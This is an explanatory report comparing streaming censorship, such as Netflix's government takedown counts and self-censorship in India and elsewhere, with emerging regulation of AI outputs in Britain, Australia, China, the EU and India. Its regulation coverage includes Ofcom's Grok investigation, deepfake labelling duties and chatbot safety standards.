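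The first Vietnamese demand on Netflix's lists, made in 2017 over the Vietnam War film *Full Metal Jacket*, came from the authority for broadcasting and electronic information, according to The Quint's *Netflix Takes Down 9 Titles on Govt Orders, None From India*. The Ministry of Information and Communications made the next two, and the culture ministry has made all of them since 2024. The early demands were about Vietnam's history and borders. Vietnam objected to the Australian spy series *Pine Gap* because a map in it showed China's claims in the South China Sea, and to the South Korean drama *Little Women* because of how it portrayed the Vietnam War. The 2024 removals covered other subjects. They included horror films, the drama *The Naked Director*, about Japan's pornography business, and two versions of the dating series *Love on the Spectrum*.

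Netflix removed the American horror film *Thanksgiving* in Vietnam in April 2024 because the ministry had denied it certification. An official refusal to certify a film can therefore be enough to take it off a streaming service there. In the dispute over *Satluj*, some Indian officials spoke as if the same were true in India, but their minister had told Parliament that it was not.

### How many titles Netflix has removed

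Netflix first disclosed its removals in a report to investors in February 2020. Axios' *Netflix reveals its 9 government takedown requests* (2020) counted nine removed titles since the company's founding, all from 2015 onwards, in response to seven written demands. Three of the demands, covering five titles, came from Singapore. Later reports gave a figure for each year and usually a list. Netflix's *Environmental Social Governance 2020* (2021) and *Environmental Social Governance Report 2021* (2022) list the removals for the next two years, and its *2025 Environmental Social Governance Report* has the most recent list.

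| Period | Netflix's figure | Titles | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to February 2020 | 9 | 9 | Singapore 5; Germany, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam 1 each |
| Rest of 2020 | 4 | 4 | Singapore 2, Turkey 2 |
| 2021 | 7 | 7 | Singapore 2, Turkey 2; the Philippines, Russia and Vietnam 1 each |
| 2022 | 3 | 3 | Singapore, Turkey and Vietnam 1 each |
| 2023 | 3 | at least 3 | total only |
| 2024 | 5 | 10 | Vietnam 8, Turkey 2 |
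| 2025 | 4 | 4 | Vietnam 3, Mexico 1 |

The table counts a title once for each country that had it removed, even if Netflix withdrew only one episode. *Pine Gap* therefore appears twice in 2021, once for Vietnam, which had the whole series removed, and once for the Philippines, which objected to two episodes.

Netflix's annual figures add up to 35 removals, but at least 40 titles were removed. The difference comes from 2024, when Netflix counted numbered entries in its list, one of which covers five titles. The annual figures therefore show a slight fall from 2024 to 2025, although the number of titles removed fell by more than half. Mexico's 2025 demand to remove *Goles en Contra* came from the country's industrial property office, which deals with matters such as trade marks, so it was not content regulation.

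Vietnam accounts for 14 of the 37 titles that can be assigned to a country, and 11 of those date from 2024 and 2025. Singapore has ten, none from those two years, and Turkey has seven. Six of Singapore's titles are about cannabis or psychedelic drugs, among them *Cooked with Cannabis* and the documentary series *How to Change Your Mind*. Two more from Singapore have religious subjects, *The Last Temptation of Christ* and the Brazilian comedy *The Last Hangover*. Both appear in ChannelNews' *Netflix Caved To Govt Pressure Nine Times On Takedowns*, which lists the first nine removals.

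The only Saudi title is an episode of *Patriot Act*, a satirical series in which the comedian Hasan Minhaj criticised Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator sent Netflix a legal notice in December 2018, relying on the country's cybercrime law. According to PEN America, which condemned the removal, that law criminalises material that harms public order, religious values, public morals or privacy. A state with a law that broad can control a streaming service without a film board or broadcasting code. Netflix said it supported artistic freedom but had removed the episode, only in Saudi Arabia, after receiving a valid legal demand, according to a statement reproduced in VODzilla.co's *Netflix reveals titles removed at government censorship demands*. Saudi viewers could still find the episode on YouTube.

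Netflix says it complied with every request it counted from 2020 to 2025. Still, about forty removals in eleven years is few for a company that operates in more than 190 countries and had over 300 million paying members at the end of 2024. Judging by that count alone, governments would seem to interfere with streaming only rarely.

### What the counts omit

India is the clearest reason to doubt that conclusion. No Indian removal appears among the first nine titles or in any of the later itemised lists. Yet in January 2024 Netflix withdrew the Tamil film *Annapoorani*, about a Brahmin woman who becomes a chef and cooks meat, after Hindu groups protested and complained to the police. Netflix said it had acted at the request of the film's licensor. No government body had demanded the removal, so the film did not meet Netflix's definition for its 2024 list and does not appear there.

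The lists also leave out films that a service decides not to show. *Santosh*, a police thriller by the British-Indian director Sandhya Suri, premiered at Cannes in 2024 and was Britain's entry for the Oscar for best international feature. Its Indian cinema release, due in January 2025, fell through after the film board asked for cuts, reportedly to scenes of police brutality. Lionsgate Play then announced that it would stream the film from 17 October. Republic World's *Lionsgate Play Removes Santosh From Streaming List Last Minute* (2025) reports that the service dropped the film at the last minute and deleted its announcement. Suri noted that the law does not require streaming services to get the board's approval, and suggested that they may adopt its objections "of their own accord for a harmonious universe".

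Suri's explanation is reasonable, and the removal of *Satluj* nine months later made it more so. Still, Suri was guessing at the company's motives, and a licensing dispute could look much the same from outside. Both films showed police violence, and both came to streaming after the board had demanded cuts that their makers would not fully accept. ZEE5 streamed *Satluj* anyway, and the film was removed within two days. The board has no legal power over streaming, but a service can infer from its objections which films the government is likely to dislike. If a cautious company avoids those films, the board influences what people watch at home without issuing an order.

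Control can also prevent a series from being made. In 2020 the Turkish screenwriter Ece Yörenç said that Netflix had cancelled a series, *If Only*, before filming because the authorities refused a permit over a gay character. A list of removals can't include cancelled projects like this, jokes that writers leave out, or cuts that a producer makes before a service buys a film. Outsiders also can't identify suppressed films by comparing Netflix's catalogues across countries, because the catalogues also vary with licensing rights.

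No one knows how many films streaming services withhold to avoid government objections, and not every missing film has been censored. Published removal counts are a poor guide, and could even fall as self-censorship grows, because a government has less to remove if services learn what it dislikes and stop offering it. A falling count could also mean that the government has lost interest, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. The distinction between formal removal and self-censorship matters to filmmakers because a formal order can be challenged in court, as Indian publishers have done with parts of the IT Rules, while a director has very little to appeal against when a company privately decides not to show a film.

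## The case that AI outputs will come under existing content law

Governments regulated streaming largely by having existing regulators apply familiar rules to companies those rules had not covered. People who expect AI outputs to go the same way start from the fact that those regulators still exist. Chatbots now reach the same people as film and television and can do some of the same harm. The most popular ones come from companies with a lot to lose in the countries where they operate.

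The clearest part of the case is that AI outputs can cause harm. A sexualised fake of a real woman injures her in the same way whether someone drew it by hand or generated it with a model. A message encouraging a teenager to attempt suicide may be more dangerous from a chatbot than on a web page, because the conversation can go on for hours. Content rules protect children most, and children use chatbots more than adults do. Ofcom found that both children and adults use them for companionship.

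An existing regulator also has staff, legal powers and some practice in using them. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a January 2026 note by the law firm Katten, reports that Ofcom had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines in less than a year of enforcing the Online Safety Act. A new AI regulator would have to hire people and write procedures before it could do as much.

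Large companies also have reasons to obey. Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, explains that the biggest technology companies typically have British assets, which bailiffs can seize if a fine goes unpaid. A company that sells subscriptions to millions of people in Britain will usually find it cheaper to comply than to leave. Netflix seems to have made a similar calculation in Turkey.

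According to the same letter, by October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling over £7 million, but only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them. Ofcom had concentrated on small, risky services, most of them based abroad. The argument from assets therefore applies to the few companies behind the popular chatbots, but much less to an obscure image generator run from another country.

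### What broadcasting could offer

Ofcom made an early version of this argument before chatbots were in wide use. In September 2018 it published *Addressing harmful online content*, a discussion paper on what its experience of regulating television could offer people designing rules for the internet. In a speech that week, Sharon White, then its chief executive, complained that viewers faced a "standards lottery", with the same content subject to different rules, or none, depending on where they watched it (News Media Association, 2018). White wanted audiences protected "irrespective of the screen they watch", according to The National.

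The paper's principles are broad. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, lists among them protection from harm, freedom of expression, adaptability, transparency, proportionate sanctions and independent decisions. Almost any regulator could accept these, and Ofcom offered them only as principles that "could be relevant". As the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, Ofcom left the design of new law to government and Parliament. An Ofcom executive later told a UK Parliament committee that the regulator had not meant to put forward proposals. The paper is therefore evidence of how Ofcom thinks about new media, but it is not a plan for regulating AI.

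Its account of why the internet is harder to regulate than television is more useful here. A summary by the research library Altiorem gives three reasons. People create and share far more material online than broadcasters do, the material is more varied and includes private conversations, and platforms merely host what other people make. Generative models make the volume problem worse, and most of what a chatbot does is private conversation. But the point about hosting mostly doesn't apply, because a chatbot's provider can steer the model. The user's request also matters, but a regulator has better grounds for holding the provider responsible for a chatbot's outputs than it had for holding Facebook responsible for users' posts in 2018.

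### Chatbots as the next platform

Academic support for extending existing approaches comes mostly from a different comparison. In *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, compares generative AI with search engines and social media and calls it "more of an evolution than a revolution." Abiri groups all three as digital media platforms because a few global companies control them, algorithms shape what each person sees, and they depend on huge amounts of data.

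Abiri argues that these shared features cause shared problems. One is the "bypass effect", in which information reaches people without passing through the local editors and norms that used to filter it. National regulators made much the same complaint about foreign streaming services. Another is the echo chamber, where people mostly encounter views they already hold. Abiri expects chatbots to make this worse than social media did, because a chatbot can tailor its answers to a single person.

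Abiri concludes that regulation should aim to make media institutions trustworthy, and that laws built around measurable risks do this badly. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by the danger they pose. Abiri would rather start from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because it deals explicitly with online media. But much of the rest of Abiri's programme would need new law, including changes to platforms' legal immunity, a duty to put users' interests first when handling their data, and a role for local civil society groups in moderating content. Abiri also warns that governments left search and social media unregulated for decades, and could repeat the mistake if they treat AI as wholly unprecedented.

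Appel and colleagues (2025) make a more modest claim in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They observe that AI companies already face allegations of political bias like those made against social media companies. They recommend transparency, oversight boards and access for researchers to counter both bias and the perception of it. They also want more investment in safety teams, more social science research, a more global perspective, and attention to known concerns such as young people's wellbeing and elections. These measures could be adopted under existing laws or new ones, so the paper supports learning from the past more than any particular extension of the law.

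Neither work compares AI with broadcasting, and the choice of comparison affects what a regulator would do. Regulating chatbot providers like broadcasters would make them answer for every reply, though none can guarantee that every reply will comply, while regulating them like social networks would require them to assess the risks and take proportionate precautions. Britain has taken the social network approach, through the Online Safety Act 2023.

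### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Under Ofcom's open letter of November 2024 and its later guidance, whether the Online Safety Act covers a service with links to the United Kingdom depends on what its chatbot can do. Slaughter and May's *Ofcom open letter clarifies how Online Safety Act will apply to GenAI* summarises the letter.

| What the chatbot does | Type of service under the Act | What the duties reach |
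|---|---|---|
| Lets users share its answers with each other, join group chats with it, or build chatbots for others to use | User-to-user service | Content that users share with each other |
| Searches more than one website or database | Search service | Content that people find in or through the search results |
| Generates pornographic images, video or audio | Pornography service | Children's access, through age checks |
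| None of these | Not covered | Nothing |

Standalone chatbots belong in the last row unless they can generate pornography. The Act's definitions limit its main duties to services that let users share content with each other or search other websites, and standalone chatbots offer neither.

The rules can cover a service without covering everything it generates. A chatbot that can search may answer one question from the web and the next from its model alone, and Ofcom (2026) explains that images or videos made without a search are generally outside the rules unless users can share them or they are pornographic. These distinctions have little to do with how dangerous the content is. A company could also reduce its duties by removing a sharing button.

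The pornography category has allowed Ofcom to act against some AI services, but only over who can use them. In January 2026 it began investigating whether Novi checks users' ages properly. Novi's character chatbot had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in Britain, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Ofcom had already fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make pictures of people undressed, and Katten records that the fine was for weak age checks. The duty to check ages does not cover what an adult does after passing the check, such as making a fake nude of a colleague.

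### The Grok investigation

The largest test so far concerns Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok inside the social network X or through a standalone service. At the start of 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using it on X to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January, around the time that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

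The investigation was possible because X is a user-to-user service. Ofcom could ask whether X had assessed the risk that such images would spread, taken proportionate steps to prevent it, and removed them quickly when it learned of them. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it was unable to investigate the creation of illegal images on xAI's standalone Grok service, though it was still considering whether xAI had broken the age-check rules on pornography. Three days later it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to request one. A person who asked standalone Grok for such an image could then be committing an offence, while xAI had no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop the model from making it.

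The investigation of X has moved slowly. Digital Policy Alert, a database of changes in digital policy, records that on 17 February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to examine X and Grok. Ofcom then found that some accounts could see age-restricted pornography on X without proof of age, though only under specific conditions and not because of the Grok problem, and X fixed this. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), on 14 October the regulator set aside the parts of the case about children's safety to concentrate on illegal content, without making findings on the parts it set aside. Nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional decision. It planned another update before the end of the year.

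This case gives both sides evidence. Ofcom opened a formal investigation a week after first contacting X, under a law that Parliament passed before Grok was released, which supports the view that existing law can cope. But Ofcom could not act on the same images when a user made them with the same chatbot outside X.

### The power to widen the Act

The government responded by widening the existing Online Safety Act. On 16 February 2026 it promised to bring chatbot providers under the Act's illegal-content duties (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026)). Two weeks later it tabled the amendment that became section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act. Ministers Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt told the opposition that the Online Safety Act had an "uneven application" to generative AI (*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026)).

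The House of Lords preferred a harsher approach and voted on 18 March to make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that the government opposed this because it wanted to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services. The final Act does create narrower offences of making or supplying tools designed to generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images.

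Section 248 lets ministers require AI providers to assess risks, report child sexual abuse material and deal with fraudulent advertisements. Ministers may also exempt some kinds of service, set thresholds and rewrite the Act's definitions, except its definition of harm. They may go further than the existing law in one respect, by imposing duties about every kind of illegal AI content even where the matching duty on social networks covers only a list of priority offences. Both Houses must approve the regulations.

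The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) defends the power by arguing that the new duties would resemble the old ones, so it "would not present a major departure" from current regulation. This is almost exactly the argument for extending existing content law to AI outputs. But the memorandum also concedes that chatbots work differently from search engines and social networks and need "more tailored duties". One difficulty is that the duties depend on content being illegal, and many speech offences depend on what a person knew or intended. A model's reply has no human speaker in the ordinary sense, so ministers may have to decide whose state of mind counts.

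The consultation of 8 December 2026 leaves the main choices open. It asks which services the duties should cover and what providers should have to do. Its scope includes generators of images, video and audio, as well as tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and the government has promised regulations later that year. Ministers must also give Parliament a progress report by 31 December 2026. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) predicted in May that the change was unlikely before 2027.

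Section 248 does not cover legal content that may harm children. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed in April 2026, lets ministers restrict children's access to particular internet services or features. According to Osborne Clarke, the government consulted earlier that year on minimum ages and time limits for chatbots. Britain may therefore use separate powers to regulate what chatbots generate and which children may use them.

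### Australia applies film categories to AI

Australia's rules are more directly connected to film. Its Classification Board rates films under a national code. R18+ and X18+ films are for adults only, and X18+ is for sexually explicit films. The Board can also refuse classification (RC), which makes it illegal to sell or publicly show the film.

Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, which is unrelated to the British law of the same name, builds on these ratings. Class 1 material is anything that the Board has refused to classify or would be likely to refuse, and class 2 is anything rated X18+ or R18+, or likely to be. Most online material never goes to the Board, so the eSafety Commissioner, the online regulator, has to judge what the Board would probably decide. Material that is not a film, publication or game, including the text of a chatbot's reply, gets the rating it would probably receive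 as a film.

Australian regulators use film ratings to describe the outputs that a generative AI provider must prevent, because a model has no finished work to rate in advance. An industry standard in force since December 2024 has a category for "high impact" generative AI services, which let users make material and can produce content in the most restricted film ratings. A provider in this category must assess the risk, test its system and keep improving its safeguards against the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist content.

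Capacity is a very broad test, since almost any large model could produce something that the Board would refuse to classify if its safeguards failed. The standard therefore excludes services whose controls make the risk immaterial. In practice, whether a general chatbot falls into the category depends on how well its safeguards work, which the regulator has to find out by testing samples of output. Further codes that took effect in March 2026 use the adult ratings to protect children, for example by requiring age checks on companion chatbots that can produce sexually explicit material.

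The Board considers a scene in the context of the whole film, including its artistic merit and intended audience, and may pass a violent scene in a serious drama that it would refuse elsewhere. An AI provider that sets a filter in advance has no whole work to consider. It will probably block some fiction that the Board would have rated R18+, because blocking too much is safer for the company than blocking too little. Still, the standard has had effects. In 2025 the commissioner warned a British company behind several popular nudification sites, and the company then stopped Australians from using them.

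### A new law for an old regulator

A sceptic could accept this about Britain and reply that it has nothing to do with extending broadcasting law, because the Online Safety Act is a separate statute that Parliament happened to give to the regulator that already supervised television.

The comparison between streaming and AI outputs is weaker than it first appears. In July 2018 a House of Commons committee recommended using Ofcom's content rules for broadcasters as a basis for standards online, but Parliament instead passed an Act with no general requirement of accuracy or impartiality for the services it covers. Ofcom publishes findings against individual television programmes, but when it announced its investigation of X, it said that it "is not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts to take down, as Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* reports. The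 Media Act also needed a new legal category for foreign services, but Ofcom wrote a code for that category that closely follows its broadcasting code. Nobody in the British government is proposing anything like that for chatbots.

The objection is weaker if "existing content law" means the law that exists now. By 2026 the Online Safety Act was already established, and the plan to bring chatbots under it by changing definitions is what supporters of extension would predict. Older law can also be extended, as in Australia, which first applied film ratings to internet content in 2000 through an amendment to its broadcasting statute, then carried them into its 2021 Act and from there to AI. On this evidence, rules on illegal material and protecting children are the most likely to reach AI outputs through existing regulators. Extending broadcasting's rules on impartiality or offence would need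 a new decision by Parliament.

The claim that regulators already have the codes and staff is also somewhat overstated. Ofcom has experience, but it has no code for AI services and would have to write one. Smith (2026), a lawyer critical of the Act, points out in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a law requiring Ofcom to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years to put into effect. Ofcom has described similar limits on its pace to a Lords committee. Woodhouse expects the Act to be fully in force by mid-2027, so Ofcom may have to start on the AI duties while it is still finishing the original ones.

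## The case that AI outputs need rules of their own

British ministers will have to rewrite parts of the Online Safety Act before it can cover a standalone chatbot. People who want separate AI law see this as a sign that content law doesn't suit AI outputs.

A film is the same at every showing, so a film board's decision holds for every copy. A chatbot may answer the same question differently for two people, or for one person on two days, so a regulator who rules on one answer learns little about the next. Removing an output also works badly, because the person who asked has usually seen it before anyone can complain, and the model can produce something similar a minute later.

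An AI company chooses its training data, its filters, the tests it runs before launch, and whether to mark its outputs as AI-generated, but it does not edit each output as a channel edits its schedule. Supporters of separate AI law conclude that legal duties should apply to the company's choices and not to each output.

They can also point to deception. Content rules mostly judge what a work contains, and a realistic fake video of a minister announcing a bank closure may contain nothing violent, sexual or offensive. It does harm because people believe it. Accuracy rules would apply if it were shown on the television news, but most people would see it on their phones. A label would help, and a rule requiring labels has to treat AI output differently from a drawing or a staged photograph, which ordinary content law does not do.

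These objections apply more strongly to film boards and broadcasting codes than to Britain's Online Safety Act, which already regulates systems. The Act mostly lacks a duty that applies when a model makes something, before anyone shares it. China, the European Union and India have all written such duties, in quite different ways.

### China's two regulators

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued the measures with six other central bodies, including the National Radio and Television Administration (NRTA), which regulates broadcasting and streaming.

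The measures bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not laboratories and companies that develop or use models without offering them to the public. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, even though no editor reviews the output. Article 4 lists what a service must not generate, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, threats to national unity, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. Chinese websites and broadcasters had worked under much the same list for years. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, remove it and report it, which are also familiar duties, but it must then retrain the model as well, which no broadcaster ever had to do.

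In China, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. For a consumer chatbot, this works much like the approval a film needs before release, except that the authorities approve the system and never see most of what it produces. Under the Standardization Administration of China's national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since 1 November 2025, a company tests its model with sample questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A film board could not acceptably let through one unacceptable film in ten, but a pass rate of this kind is probably the best a regulator can require of a system with no fixed set of outputs.

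China's internet and broadcasting regulators, together with the ministries for industry and public security, then issued labelling rules on 14 March 2025, which took effect that September (Technology's Legal Edge, *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content*, 2025). The rules require a visible label telling people that AI made the content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The hidden label records the type of content, the provider's name or code, and a content number (Linklaters, *China dual-track AIGC labelling and latest AI regulatory development*).

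Four groups have duties. The companies that generate content must apply the labels. App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check its labeling. Users must declare the AI content they post. Platforms have the most elaborate task, set out in AGORA's English translation of the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. If a platform finds a hidden label in a file, it must tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared AI use, the platform must warn that the content may be AI-made. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of generation, it must mark the content as suspected AI content. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* adds that nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so.

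Large companies complied quickly, at least on the surface. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the developer Zhipu AI put an "AI-generated" notice in its chatbot and a disclaimer in any text users copy from it. Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator went further and barred platforms from publishing a short video until the uploader picks a label from a compulsory list, which covers fictional and AI-generated material.

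The broadcasting regulator, the NRTA, keeps its authority because the 2023 measures leave in place any separate state rules on news, film, television and the arts. It has focused mainly on micro-dramas, series with episodes of under twenty minutes that people mostly watch on their phones. In February 2025, before AI dominated the format, the NRTA introduced three tiers of review and licensing. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reports that the tiers depended on budget and subject, so a series about politics, diplomacy or military affairs faced stricter scrutiny even if it had a low budget. In November 2025 the NRTA brought AI-generated animated series into this system for the first time, according to Panda Shorts (2025), an industry newsletter.

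It then ran a month-long campaign in January 2026 against AI-altered clips that distort the Four Great Classical Novels, revolutionary history or national heroes, as CGTN's *China launches campaign to curb abusive use of AI-altered videos* (2025) describes. These subjects were sensitive on Chinese television long before people could alter them with AI.

China's new micro-drama rules took effect on 1 September 2026. They keep three classes, ban eleven kinds of content, such as material that endangers national security or distorts the nation's history, and require a prominent AI label on every episode, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's Chinese-language report *中國9月起施行新規* (2026). Under the June draft, described in Global Times' *China releases draft regulation on micro-drama development* (2026), expensive, mid-budget and politically sensitive series would need approval from a provincial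 or higher authority before release. Platforms would review low-budget series on general themes themselves and assign each an identification code.

The number of micro-dramas helps explain why the regulator wanted platforms to do some of the reviewing. Xinhua's *China backs live-action dramas as AI-made micro-dramas dominate releases* (2026) reports that China released 430,000 in the first eight months of 2026, thirteen times the total for 2025, and that AI made more than 90% of them. That is nearly 1,800 a day. In November the NRTA nevertheless told platforms to have people review all content before release, according to Jiang's *China reiterates support for live-action micro-dramas, vows to regulate AI productions* (2026). Prior certification still fits AI dramas in principle because each is a finished work, but a thorough human check seems doubtful at this volume.

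### The European Union's duty to disclose

The EU regulates AI mainly as a product, through the AI Act of 2024. Article 50 of the Act sets transparency duties for providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and for deployers, who use one in their work rather than for purely personal purposes. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed one of these duties for existing systems and added two bans.

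| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark outputs so that software can detect them as AI-made | Providers | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |
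| Not supply or use systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |

The marking duty is the most novel. Under a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, providers should combine at least two techniques, such as signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, has found no single technique that meets the Act's standard. Plain text can't carry metadata, so one technique is enough there, and passages of under about 150 words need no watermark. Providers must also offer a tool, normally free, for checking whether content came from their system. By February 2027, watermark detectors must work across companies, so that a journalist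 with a suspicious picture doesn't have to try each provider's detector.

Deepfakes need a label that people can see, and the provider's hidden mark doesn't count. Content qualifies as a deepfake if an audience could take it for real, whatever the maker intended, so a digitally de-aged actor can qualify. A film-maker can disclose this in a way that does not spoil the film. Written work has an exception that comes directly from media law. AI text on a matter of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, the same idea that makes a streaming service answerable for its catalogue. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* explains that the reviewer has to check facts, that any substantive AI edit afterwards cancels the exception, and that the public must be able to identify whoever is responsible.

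These duties do not cover the content itself, but the amendment of July 2026 shows how a system duty can. It bans tools built to make sexual fakes, and also general image generators if such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Its preamble suggests measures such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and acting on reports of misuse. A regulator can act without finding a particular picture on a particular site, a power Ofcom lacked over standalone Grok in February 2026. The amendment takes its definition of child sexual abuse material from a 2011 directive.

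Enforcement falls to market surveillance authorities named by each member state, not to broadcasting regulators as such. Authorities of this kind also check goods such as toys and machinery. The Commission's AI Office generally takes over when the same company or corporate group builds both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it, or when the AI is part of a very large platform or search engine. A breach of the transparency duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

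### India's shorter deadlines

India amended existing rules instead of writing a separate statute. On 10 February 2026, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology added a legal category called "synthetically generated information" to the IT Rules, whose code of ethics also covers streaming services, and gave companies ten days to prepare. According to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026), the category covers audio and visual material that software has created or altered so that it looks real and people are likely to mistake it for a real person or event. It excludes all text, as well as routine editing, honest document-making and changes that improve accessibility.

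The rules apply to intermediaries, a broad class in Indian law that includes platforms, hosts and search engines, and add duties for those that offer tools for making synthetic content. These companies must use technical measures to stop people from making certain content with their tools, including child abuse images, false documents, material about explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people. Other synthetic content must carry a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata that traces it to the tool. The ministry dropped a requirement from an October 2025 draft that the label fill at least 10% of a picture. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical tools to check the answer.

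The part closest to older media control is the set of deadlines for removal and complaints.

| What triggers the duty | Earlier deadline | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, sexual images, impersonation or morphed pictures | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Complaint about other content concerning an individual | 72 hours | 36 hours |
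| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to unlawful content in general, whether or not AI made it, so an amendment that the government presented as an answer to deepfakes has also given officials faster control over ordinary posts. A limit of two or three hours may make sense for a fake nude, which spreads quickly and does obvious harm. But it leaves a platform very little time to check whether an order against a political video is lawful, and the company's safest course is to remove the video.

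A company that neglects these duties can lose its safe harbour, the exemption from liability for what users post, and may then face fines or prosecution. This threat is strong against a social network but may be weaker against an AI company, because the exemption protects those who handle other people's material, and it is unclear whether a model's own output ever qualified.

### New methods, old categories

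These three regimes are new mostly in their methods. Hidden marks, sample tests, compulsory declarations by uploaders and duties to retrain a model have no real equivalent in film or broadcasting law. The harms they address are mostly old ones. China forbids AI outputs on roughly the same grounds as broadcasts, India lists obscenity and impersonation, and the EU's newest bans concern sexual abuse. Legislators have good reason to reuse categories, since courts have already interpreted them and companies already train staff to recognise them. As a result, a "separate" AI law can differ less from existing law than its name suggests, and a country with broad speech restrictions will tend to write them into its AI rules too.

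Social media companies made a similar choice, mostly before any labelling law bound them. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, studied web pages collected between April and June 2025 from 40 popular platforms with services in English. Twenty-seven platforms had explicit rules for AI-generated content, and 25 of those covered it with their existing rules on things like impersonation, hate and sexual abuse. SoundCloud, for instance, added a few words about AI to its ban on impersonating people. Only five restricted AI content that broke no other rule. Two of the five imposed bans, Stack Overflow on AI-written answers and Yelp on AI-written reviews.

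Labels were the main addition. Eighteen platforms had rules or systems for disclosing AI content, but only nine defined it, and their definitions differed. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning has generated or modified, while the Japanese art site Pixiv counts only work that AI did all or most of. A picture lightly edited with AI would therefore count on TikTok but not on Pixiv. Thirteen platforms apply labels automatically, but only Pinterest and Vimeo described a way to appeal against a mistaken one.

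Gao and colleagues argue that existing laws often fail to deal with AI content because their definitions are out of date, which leaves platforms without clear guidance. Their main example is copyright, but they also mention low-quality AI material mass-produced for money, which neither copyright nor deepfake law can stop. This supports part of the case for new rules, though they propose updating existing law and issuing standard guidelines rather than starting again. Their evidence covers what platforms promised in the spring of 2025, not what they did. Google, whose YouTube is in the sample, funded the study and employs one of its authors.

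### Duplication and gaps

Critics complain that separate regimes repeat existing law. In the EU, someone who makes and posts a sexual fake of a colleague may already break national criminal law, and the platform that hosts it has duties under the Digital Services Act. The AI Act now also bans AI systems that make such fakes, and their use for that purpose. The preamble to the 2026 amendment recognises the risk of duplication and reminds states not to punish the same conduct twice. In China, the maker of an AI micro-drama may have to follow the internet regulator's labelling rules, put the broadcasting regulator's separate label on each episode, and go through the review system. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) lists internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities among those that may punish a breach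 of the labelling measures.

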